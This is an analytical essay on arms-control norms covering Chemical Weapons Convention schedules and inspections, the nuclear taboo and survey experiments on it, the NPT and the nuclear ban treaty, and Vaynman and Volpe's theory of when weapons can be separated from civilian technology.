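Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have been used as weapons, or closely resemble those that have, and that have little or no permitted use. It includes sarin and sulfur mustard (mustard gas). The treaty allows members to make Schedule 1 chemicals only in small amounts, for purposes such as medical research and protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that companies do not produce in large commercial quantities. Chemicals that pose a risk and that companies may produce in large quantities fall under Schedule 3.

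A chemical's commercial importance partly determines how closely inspectors watch it. Phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, is on Schedule 3 because industry makes so much of it. Thiodiglycol is only a precursor of mustard gas and has civilian uses in inks and dyes, but it is on the stricter Schedule 2. Chlorine, which Germany released at Ypres, is not on any schedule.

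Factories can fall under the treaty even if they make none of the chemicals listed in its schedules. A country generally has to declare a site that produced more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

### When does phosgene become a weapon?

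A factory that makes 5,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and turns nearly all of it into plastics would be subject to the rules in Part VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online.

Because the factory makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene, its government must declare it to the OPCW every year. The declaration gives the owner, the location, the plant's main activities and the purpose of the phosgene. The government has to report output only as a range, in this case 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a competitor would learn little even if it saw the form.

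The factory also makes more than 200 tonnes, so it is subject to routine inspection. The OPCW chooses sites at random, but gives some weight to geography and to what it knows about each site. Its inspectors mainly check that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. They can examine storage areas, pipes, control equipment and the outside of the reaction vessels, but they can see the company's records only if they and the government agree that this would help.

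Before the company can sell phosgene to a buyer in a country outside the treaty, its government must obtain a certificate from the buyer's government. In the certificate, the buyer's government names the end user, states the quantity and intended use, and promises that nobody will pass the chemical on.

Suppose an official sets aside one tonne of this phosgene, until now an ordinary industrial chemical, for the army to use against enemy troops. That tonne becomes a chemical weapon as soon as someone holds it for that purpose, even if it is still in its original tank and no one has built a shell to carry it. The 30-tonne threshold determines only which factories governments must declare. It does not make 5,000 tonnes intended for plastics illegal, or allow even one kilogram for an attack.

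The same steps apply to thiodiglycol, but under stricter rules, which are in Part VII of the same annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| | Phosgene | Thiodiglycol |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 3 | 2 |
| Yearly amount above which a government must declare the site | 30 tonnes produced | 1 tonne produced, processed or consumed |
| Yearly amount above which routine inspections are possible | 200 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
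| Minimum notice of an inspection | 120 hours | 48 hours |
| Longest inspection, unless both sides agree to extend it | 24 hours | 96 hours |
| Most routine inspections of one site in a year | 2 | 2 |
| Sales to countries outside the treaty | allowed with a certificate | prohibited |

For thiodiglycol, inspectors must also check that nobody has diverted the chemical to a prohibited use, and the company must show them the relevant records. In its declaration, a British firm must list the UK companies it bought the chemical from and those it supplied, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025). It is a criminal offence to knowingly give false information or to miss the deadline without a reasonable excuse.

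### Inspections on demand and trade secrets

Routine inspections cover declared sites, but a cheating government would presumably hide its weapons elsewhere. Any member can therefore request a challenge inspection of another. According to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, members have accepted inspections "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. The suspected government must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, and the accuser may send an observer if that government agrees.

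In practice this principle has limits. The host can use "managed access" to restrict what inspectors see, by locking documents in safes and covering sensitive equipment. A 1998 US law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The threat of one may deter some cheating, but it becomes less believable the longer no member requests one.

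The treaty also protects the information companies hand over. Its confidentiality annex is as binding as the main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. In Britain a company can mark its declaration with one of four grades of secrecy. Even at the lowest, "not restricted", the OPCW cannot release the information until British officials have asked the company for permission.

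### Why chemical companies accepted the treaty

According to Vaynman and Volpe, the chemical industry at first wanted to avoid intrusive monitoring, but governments persuaded it to accept inspections. This was easier because chemical companies in many countries already reported to domestic regulators and received their inspectors, since toxic products can harm workers and neighbours. International inspections therefore added to a burden that these companies were used to. The technology was also mature and widespread by the 1990s, so a foreign inspector who walked through a typical plant would see little that a competitor did not already know.

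In return, the companies influenced the rules. They helped negotiators write procedures to protect commercial information, and the resulting rules suited them. Declarations of phosgene use broad ranges, inspections focus on the declared plant, and inspectors of a phosgene site cannot demand every record. The rules also limit how many inspections a country can receive each year at Schedule 3 sites and factories that make unlisted chemicals. The limit is three plus 5 percent of the number of such sites the country has declared, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites would therefore receive at most eight.

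Companies may also have supported the treaty to protect their reputations. A company that opposed inspections would have had to explain publicly why it did not want anyone to check for poison gas. Supporting the treaty let a company distance itself from the weapons at little cost to its business.

The remaining burdens on companies were mostly staff time, paperwork and some loss of privacy. The OPCW has historically planned 241 industry inspections a year worldwide, but thousands of plants make relevant chemicals, so many are not inspected in a given year. Some companies avoid even the paperwork. A British firm, for example, need not declare a mixture that contains 30 percent thiodiglycol or less. Companies also gave up very little revenue. Schedule 1 chemicals had few commercial uses to begin with, and although the treaty ended some exports to countries outside it, there were fewer such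 countries as membership grew.

Biotechnology companies reacted differently. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, and when governments later tried to add them, the industry strongly opposed the plan. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical and biological technology in the same category because, in both, outsiders can hardly tell military from civilian work, the weapons are isolated within the armed forces, and civilian use is widespread. They attribute the different outcomes to the state of the industries. Biotechnology firms were making rapid discoveries and had valuable secrets to protect, so inspections could harm them far more than chemical firms.

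This explanation is plausible, but it relies on a judgement made after both outcomes were known. It suggests that wide civilian use need not prevent inspections, though they are easier to secure once an industry is mature. The chemical companies accepted foreign inspectors more than a century after their industry became large.

### How the norm has held up

Iraq repeatedly broke the Geneva Protocol in the 1980s. It used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, and in March 1988 its forces killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. For most of the war it denied this, even as the evidence accumulated. BackStory presents the denials as oddly contributing to the norm, because they implied that using gas was abnormal. But denials are easy to make. Many governments preferred Iraq to Iran and kept supporting it, so Iraq lost little standing while the war lasted.

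Syria faced a stronger reaction. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) argued within weeks that the attack was reinforcing the norm, since both sides denied responsibility and governments around the world expressed outrage. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under threat of American air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

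This judgement came too early. Syrian government forces later used chlorine, and in 2017 they used sarin again. International investigators attributed several of the attacks to the government, and in 2021 the members of the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty, including its right to vote. After the government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to help find and destroy what was left of the programme.

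Syria also shows a drawback of condemning a chemical's use as a weapon without restricting the chemical itself. A country can surrender its sarin, but it still needs chlorine to treat drinking water. The treaty made chlorine attacks illegal but left Syria with the means to carry them out.

Other cases were assassinations or attempted assassinations. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. In 2018 attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and a local woman later died after handling the discarded container. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with a related agent in 2020. North Korea and Russia denied involvement. Members of the treaty responded to the Salisbury attack by adding Novichok agents to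 Schedule 1. The general purpose criterion already made these agents illegal as weapons, but the change brought them under the strictest rules for declaration and inspection.

The most serious recent allegations of chemical weapons use come from the war in Ukraine. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent on Schedule 3 that farmers also use to treat soil. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use of chemical weapons had become widespread. Russia denies this and has made its own accusations against Ukraine. In three reports published between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed only that samples from the front contained CS, a type of tear gas, and did not say who had used it.

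Russia has lost some diplomatic standing, though the loss is small for a country fighting a major war. In November 2023 it failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council, on which it had always sat.

These violations are too numerous for chemical weapons to be completely taboo, and several governments evidently considered using them before doing so. Yet governments have found the stigma harder to challenge openly than the one against landmines. Finland and Poland publicly defended their return to mines as a reasonable response to a dangerous neighbour. Governments accused of using gas have usually denied it or blamed their enemies, and none now campaigns for the right to use it. Military need is part of the reason, since gas would do little to help Finland defend its border.

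### Which part of the technology was disgraced?

Sarin and a few other substances with almost no civilian use are stigmatized in themselves. Other chemicals are stigmatized only when they are made or used for weapons. Phosgene, thiodiglycol and chlorine remained respectable products, and their makers can advertise, borrow money and recruit graduates without embarrassment.

A supplier can still be disgraced if he knows his customer intends to make weapons. In the 1980s Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, which Iraq turned into mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Other firms went on selling the same chemical to ink and dye manufacturers. The stigma never threatened these firms' survival, because they could stay in business without customers like Iraq.

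## What does the nuclear taboo forbid, and what does it leave alone?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Many scholars attribute this partly to a "nuclear taboo", a widespread belief that using such a weapon first would be wrong. The taboo does not cover owning the weapons, and nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads between them. It also does not cover civilian nuclear technology, which governments have promoted since the 1950s. In 2017 campaigners won a treaty meant to make possession disgraceful too, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

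### How nuclear weapons came to seem different

In 1945 most Americans had no moral objection to the atomic bomb. American aircraft had already burned down much of Tokyo with ordinary bombs, and about 86 percent of people surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic attacks. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces how the weapon acquired its stigma over the next two decades.

President Truman began to set the bomb apart from other weapons. He gave custody of it to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces, and he told officials that it "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. In August 1948 a United Nations commission placed atomic, radiological, biological and lethal chemical weapons in a single category, "weapons of mass destruction". This associated the bomb with poison gas, which was already in disgrace. American officials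 had feared that comparison, and after the war they played down reports of radiation sickness in Japan, apparently to prevent it.

Public protest grew after the United States tested a powerful hydrogen bomb in 1954. Fallout from tests was spreading around the world, and scientists had found radioactive strontium in milk products. Churches, scientists, students and housewives campaigned against testing. In Tannenwald's account, they changed how people thought of the weapon, from a very large explosive to something more like a poison. The Soviet Union encouraged the movement because it had a larger conventional army than the West, so a ban on nuclear use would have weakened it less.

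The American government tried to stop the stigma from forming. In March 1953 President Eisenhower agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. That October the administration adopted a policy of treating them as available for use like other munitions. For several years Dulles argued in public that small nuclear weapons, which armies could aim at troops on a battlefield, should count as conventional. This distinction would in effect have let critics condemn the hydrogen bomb and accept the smaller weapons, but few people agreed with it. By August 1958 Eisenhower was telling his advisers that even the new hydrogen bombs were less powerful than world opinion.

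Tannenwald attributes the taboo to pressure from citizens' groups and the United Nations, Soviet diplomacy, the consciences of individual leaders, and habit, since each war fought without nuclear weapons made it harder to justify using them later. As in the later campaign against landmines, activists and weaker states worked against the wishes of a superpower, but the antinuclear movement also had the support of the other superpower, which the landmine campaign never had.

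### The siege of Khe Sanh

The Vietnam War is a hard test for the taboo, because the United States lost to a country without nuclear weapons and never used its own. It had plenty of warheads and suitable targets, such as ports, bridges and airfields. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use them.

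The Johnson administration looked most closely at nuclear options in early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops besieged an American marine base at Khe Sanh. Johnson did not want to face a decision about using nuclear weapons, and he repeatedly asked his commanders to assure him that they had enough conventional forces to hold the base. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless asked General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, to examine what nuclear weapons could do there. Westmoreland thought this was only prudent and set up a secret study group. He later wrote that a few small nuclear weapons might have ended the war quickly.

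Washington soon shut the group down because it feared the press would find out. Rumours spread anyway and caused a public outcry. The White House and the Pentagon denied that they were considering nuclear weapons, and Johnson was furious that anyone had talked about such plans. The marines held the base with conventional support.

Officials discussed the option at several meetings, so they had not ruled it out entirely. But military staffs study many plans that no president adopts, and a study alone rarely becomes a scandal. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, had met the same resistance three years earlier. He described to State Department planners several imaginary weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to produce only conventional effects on the target. In one example, the explosion would take place inside the United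 States. The planners rejected them all. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in anger, regardless of the damage.

The officials had several reasons for restraint. They worried that a nuclear attack would draw China into the war. George Ball, a senior diplomat, warned Johnson that the world would accuse the United States of using nuclear weapons only against non-white people. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, insisted decades later that he and his colleagues had simply thought using nuclear weapons was wrong and had not cared what the world would think. Tannenwald finds the claim about world opinion implausible, given how much public opinion influenced other decisions about the war.

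In 1969 President Nixon's advisers drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald thinks that Nixon probably saw nothing wrong with using nuclear weapons but held back because so many other people objected to it. If so, stigma can restrain a leader who does not share the moral objection, as long as he needs the support of people who do.

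### Deterrence, prudence or taboo?

Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone does not adequately explain the non-use of either nuclear weapons or poison gas. Fear of retaliation, the usual explanation for nuclear restraint, fits the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1950s, when each could devastate the other. It does not explain why the United States held back earlier, when it had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage. Nor does it explain why Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, or why the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan.

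Practical obstacles may explain some of these cases. During the Korean War, American commanders disagreed about whether there were good targets, and hardly any troops had trained to fight alongside nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that the army was unprepared partly because Truman was reluctant to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. She also notes that officers who favoured a nuclear attack tended to find targets and those who opposed one tended not to. Her reply is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to disprove, since almost any practical obstacle could be traced to earlier reluctance.

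Luck also mattered. In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a plan to attack China, including with nuclear weapons, if the talks to end the Korean War broke down. China accepted terms within weeks, so we don't know whether the emerging taboo would have stopped Eisenhower.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, offers a third explanation, that non-use is a tradition based on precedent. In his view, leaders value the long record of restraint and do not want to be the first to break it, whether or not they think nuclear use is immoral. The tradition and taboo theories differ over what would happen after a single nuclear attack. If restraint is only a tradition, other countries would feel free to follow the attacker's example. If it is a taboo, the attack might strengthen the general revulsion, as a notorious crime can. Tannenwald expects the second response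 if the attacker were a terrorist group or an outcast state, but she admits that even limited use might destroy the taboo, which makes it more fragile than the taboo against incest.

She claims only that no account is complete without the taboo, not that it explains everything. Eisenhower administration records support that claim well, because they show officials privately complaining about a restraint they wanted to remove.

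### Would the public object?

If ordinary people feel a taboo, they should reject nuclear weapons even when these would work better than the alternatives. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this with a survey experiment that gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different versions of the same story. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria, and compared a conventional strike on the laboratory with a nuclear one. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed.

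Even those who chose the conventional strike mostly worried about setting a dangerous precedent rather than about morality, according to *Where is the nuclear taboo* (2011), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post on an early version of the study. That concern is closer to Sagan's tradition than to a taboo.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked whether Americans would also accept the mass killing of civilians. Approval of the 1945 bombings had fallen to slightly more than 50 percent by 1994, but this may reflect Japan's present status as an ally rather than opposition to killing civilians. The researchers therefore moved the choice of 1945 to a hypothetical war with Iran. Respondents read a mock news article in which Iran violated a nuclear agreement, came under severe sanctions and attacked an American aircraft carrier (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use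 of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). The attack killed 2,403 people, the same number as Pearl Harbor.

The respondents then considered two ways the United States could win the war. It could continue a ground invasion in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or it could drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Sixty percent supported using the bomb in a version where it would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost 60 percent did in a version where it would kill two million. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that he found the lack of a drop in support politically significant. Another version added an equally effective diplomatic option, and he called its result "the good news".

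Some people also support nuclear attacks by foreign countries. American strategists had long assumed that foreigners would judge an American nuclear attack more harshly than Americans would, and Schwartz (2024) finds this argument in NSC-68, an influential policy paper of 1950. To test it, Schwartz asked people in the United States and India about imaginary nuclear attacks and randomly varied which country carried them out. Schwartz reports in Lawfare that respondents were no less supportive when the attacker was an allied or partner country than when it was their own. Between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use by a foreign country. But none of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to worry about retaliation.

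Critics question how much such experiments can show. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. Their own experiment used statements that Donald Trump made about nuclear weapons during the 2016 presidential campaign. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Sagan works, notes that attitudes can shift with the arguments people meet in press reports. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review essay, calls the evidence impressive but contested and argues that its theoretical basis is weak.

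### What this implies for leaders

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* concludes that the public is unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering nuclear weapons during a war. Its survey experiments support this, at least for the moment of decision. They are weaker evidence of whether a president would want to use the weapons, because a respondent decides within minutes and bears no responsibility, whereas a president has to deal with allies, generals and the aftermath.

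American leaders have been more reluctant than survey respondents to use nuclear weapons. About half the respondents in one survey group had chosen a nuclear strike on Syria, but Lawyers, Guns & Money observed in 2011 that virtually nobody in Washington was seriously proposing one in a preventive war against Iran. During the 1991 Gulf War, Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the defence secretary that they should not even think about nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush had privately decided not to use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons.

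The surveys are more worrying in the case of leaders like Eisenhower and Nixon, who held back mainly because they expected outrage. A similar president today might find that a majority would support him. But the demonstrators who led Nixon to abandon Duck Hook were a minority of Americans, so a stigma may depend less on what the average person would tolerate than on how many people will make trouble for the offender.

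### Possession, prestige and other bombs

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons but not possessing them, whereas taboos often forbid contact with an object as well as its use. In Tannenwald's example, a Hindu who observes the taboo on eating beef would not keep a supply of it for emergencies. Governments with nuclear weapons maintain them, train crews to launch them and threaten to use them, because deterrence works only if an enemy believes the threat. The American stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, just as officials began to complain about the taboo.

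Owning nuclear weapons can even raise a country's standing. After France's first nuclear test in 1960, President Charles de Gaulle sent a telegram that began "Hurrah for France!" Crowds celebrated in India and Pakistan when both countries tested weapons in 1998. These governments also had military reasons to want the bomb, but their citizens did not regard it as shameful.

Giving up the weapons can bring prestige too. South Africa, which built a small arsenal under apartheid, is the only country to have developed its own nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, was still citing that decision as a source of moral authority in November 2026 (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026).

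The taboo also does not forbid other kinds of destruction, and may make them easier to accept. In 1991 American officials said that they could do as much damage in Iraq with conventional weapons as with small nuclear ones, without the moral drawbacks. Coalition aircraft destroyed much of the country's electricity and water supply, and Tannenwald writes that many civilians later died from disease and from shortages of food, water and medical care. Critics had a clear line to watch between nuclear and conventional weapons, so they paid less attention to the damage done with conventional ones.

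### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953, less than two months after adopting the policy of treating nuclear weapons like other munitions, Eisenhower gave a speech at the United Nations that became known as "Atoms for Peace". He proposed that governments give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Vienna in 1957. The United States also helped dozens of countries build research reactors and trained their scientists.

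The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this generosity part of a bargain. Most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections under Article III. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that can share equipment, materials and knowledge promise to help. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their weapons for the time being, but Article VI obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament.

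International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. A government declares the amount and location of its uranium and plutonium. The inspectors compare its records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. Whether uranium is legal depends mainly on its purpose, much as with phosgene under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

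The nuclear treaty promotes civilian industry more than the chemical one does, since it offers countries technology in return for giving up weapons. Roughly 440 power reactors now produce about 9 percent of the world's electricity. Where the public has turned against nuclear power, fear of accidents and waste has usually mattered more than the taboo on nuclear war.

The reward also spread skills and materials that a government could use for weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

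Countries without nuclear weapons complain that the five recognised nuclear powers have not kept their side of the treaty's bargain. Members hold a review conference about every five years, and the one in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, blame disagreements among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States. Even the text that failed was weaker on possession than the first draft. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, negotiators had removed or weakened several passages, including one affirming that the treaty's indefinite extension did not entitle the five powers to keep their weapons indefinitely.

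### A treaty against possession

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of NGOs, set out to close this gap using methods borrowed from humanitarian disarmament. Campaigners talked about burns and radiation instead of strategy, invited survivors to speak, and negotiated without the countries that owned the weapons. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It bans developing, testing, producing, stockpiling and possessing nuclear weapons, as well as using them or threatening to. The ban on threats matters because it condemns deterrence.

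UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that the treaty has 75 members and that another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it. The Mine Ban Treaty has more than twice as many members. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations for the nuclear ban. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join, arguing that it ignored the security conditions that made deterrence necessary. No NATO member has joined. IPS found that governments at the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference repeatedly praised the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a "cornerstone" and seldom mentioned the ban treaty.

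Campaigners hoped to reach the manufacturers through their investors, as they had with cluster munitions. In January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, the Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. Since the Netherlands has not joined the treaty, ABP's decision suggests that a ban can influence investors in countries outside it. But not every such decision can be attributed to the treaty, since Norway's state oil fund had excluded Boeing, BAE Systems and several other companies over nuclear weapons in 2006, more than a decade earlier. In their own surveys, campaigners still find hundreds of banks and other investors financing the industry.

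Many funds that exclude nuclear weapons make an exception for companies that supply the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Investors can cite that treaty as an excuse to treat these arsenals as respectable, even though the newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons condemns them.

The prohibition treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, with South Africa presiding. Delegates were due to finish on 4 December with an action plan for the next five years, but no plan they adopt will bind the nuclear-armed states. Members broadly reaffirmed their commitment to eliminating nuclear weapons in the opening days and called for more countries to join, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

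Those states are moving in the opposite direction. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972. According to Africanews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters at the conference that nuclear weapons were becoming more prominent in security doctrines and political rhetoric. Even if possession has become more disgraceful since 2017, none of the nine countries has given up its weapons yet.

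The stigma on using nuclear weapons has lasted for decades partly because it barely restricts the people who profit from nuclear technology. Governments can build warheads and companies can sell reactors without violating it. Even the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons themselves, reaffirms in its preamble every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy.

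## When can a ban separate the weapon from the civilian product?

The chemical and nuclear treaties restrict weapons and leave large civilian industries in business. Governments have tried the same with warships, rockets, satellites and lasers, and some of these attempts failed completely. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration.

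### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four features: what the technology looks like, how manufacturers develop it, how armies deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. Battleships are highly distinguishable because they carry heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship has, and shipyards build them by different methods. Germs are at the other extreme because they are microscopic and much of the work on a vaccine resembles work on a weapon.

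When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, cheating is hard to detect. After the First World War, the Allies sent inspectors into Germany, where about 7,000 factories could make war material. The inspectors had orders to separate general-purpose machines from those meant for weapons, but many machines could do both. One firm, Rheinmetall, disguised its artillery production as railway work.

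Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It depends on the range of tasks the technology performs and the cost of each additional unit. Nuclear technology has enormous effects but low integration, because it is used mainly for deterrence and electricity generation and is kept at a few guarded sites. Small drones are highly integrated because they are cheap and both armies and businesses use them for many purposes.

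High integration makes inspections dangerous for the country that hosts them. Suppose governments agreed to limit armed drones, and inspectors visited a civilian drone factory to check that it was not secretly making armed ones. The inspectors would also learn how many other military drones the country could build in wartime and where an enemy could bomb to stop production. They might also learn the design of a valuable commercial power system.

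A workable treaty therefore needs enough inspection to catch cheats, but not so much that members expose their other secrets. More inspection is needed when the weapon is hard to distinguish from the civilian product, and each inspection exposes more of the host's secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe applied these ideas to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of them changed so much over time that each counts as two cases, which makes 29 in all.

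| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Expected obstacle to a treaty | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Narrowly | Few obstacles | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 |
| Easily | Widely | Inspectors may see too much | 16 | Warships, aircraft, lasers |
| With difficulty | Narrowly | Cheating is hard to detect | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
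| With difficulty | Widely | Both problems at once | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

Governments often managed to limit technologies that were widely used but easy to recognise. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships without inspectors, because spies could tell what a shipyard was building. When a treaty needed inspections, governments restricted them. The Korean armistice, for example, let inspectors count weapons only at certain ports of entry.

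Governments had mixed success in limiting technologies that were narrowly used but hard to tell apart from civilian products. They reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early firearms, the first long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles. Governments could accept nuclear inspections because an inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's army. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they mentioned no wider danger to their defences. They also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

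Technologies that are both hard to recognise and widely used fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Catching cheats would require intrusive inspections, which would reveal far too much, so there may be no arrangement governments would accept. Only one of the five cases produced an arms control treaty.

Long-range rockets show that a technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. American officials could now tell the two apart in satellite photographs. They stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

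### Satellites and the weapons that attack them

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The first satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts were confident they could spot one carrying a bomb. Governments relied on their own intelligence services to watch for violations.

In the 1970s engineers built spacecraft that could approach other objects and dock with them. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Meanwhile, armies came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began to sell satellite services to shipping firms and surveyors.

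The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown in space, on the list of banned weapons. Some Soviet analysts feared it could drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow, although its cargo bay could not open during re-entry. The Americans refused to include the shuttle but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Two more rounds of talks failed in the 1980s. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It also said that inspections might disclose too much.

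Bad relations between the superpowers don't seem to explain why the talks stalled. The talks had already stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the two governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles that June.

But the lack of a treaty did not lead to an all-out arms race. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) counts anti-satellite weapons as an example of tacit restraint, since both countries demonstrated them and then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s. In 2022 the United States also promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests. These tests are easy to condemn because they can leave thousands of pieces of debris in orbit, where other countries can track them. The promise restricts a visible act without limiting who may own the technology.

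### Germ weapons and a doubtful classification

The treaty in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Vaynman and Volpe think it still supports their theory, because it has no effective way to verify compliance. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, ran a huge secret germ weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it.

But if a weak treaty and no treaty both fit the theory, only a strong treaty in the dead zone could count against it. The Chemical Weapons Convention might be one. Vaynman and Volpe see chemical and biological weapons as alike in most respects, yet they class chemistry as narrowly used and modern biotechnology as widely used. Their reason for classing chemistry this way is that gas plays a small role in armies, which seems to be true of biological weapons as well. If they had classed chemistry as widely used too, the dead zone would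 contain one of the most intrusive inspection systems that private industry has ever accepted.

The dead zone is also based on only five cases, including motor vehicles, which governments would hardly have given up under any inspection system. The framework is a good guide to what will make a treaty difficult, but weaker evidence that a treaty is impossible.

### Can shame do without inspectors?

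The theory predicts when governments can check each other's promises, not when a practice becomes disgraceful. No government today openly claims to possess germ weapons, even though nobody could reliably check its denials. The landmine treaty has no inspectors either.

Still, both of the theory's variables probably matter to campaigners. Shaming requires an offender whom outsiders can identify. They can recognize a minefield in a charity's photograph, but they cannot tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory that way. Wide civilian use also makes shaming harder, because many respectable people work with the technology and will resent an accusation that seems to include them.

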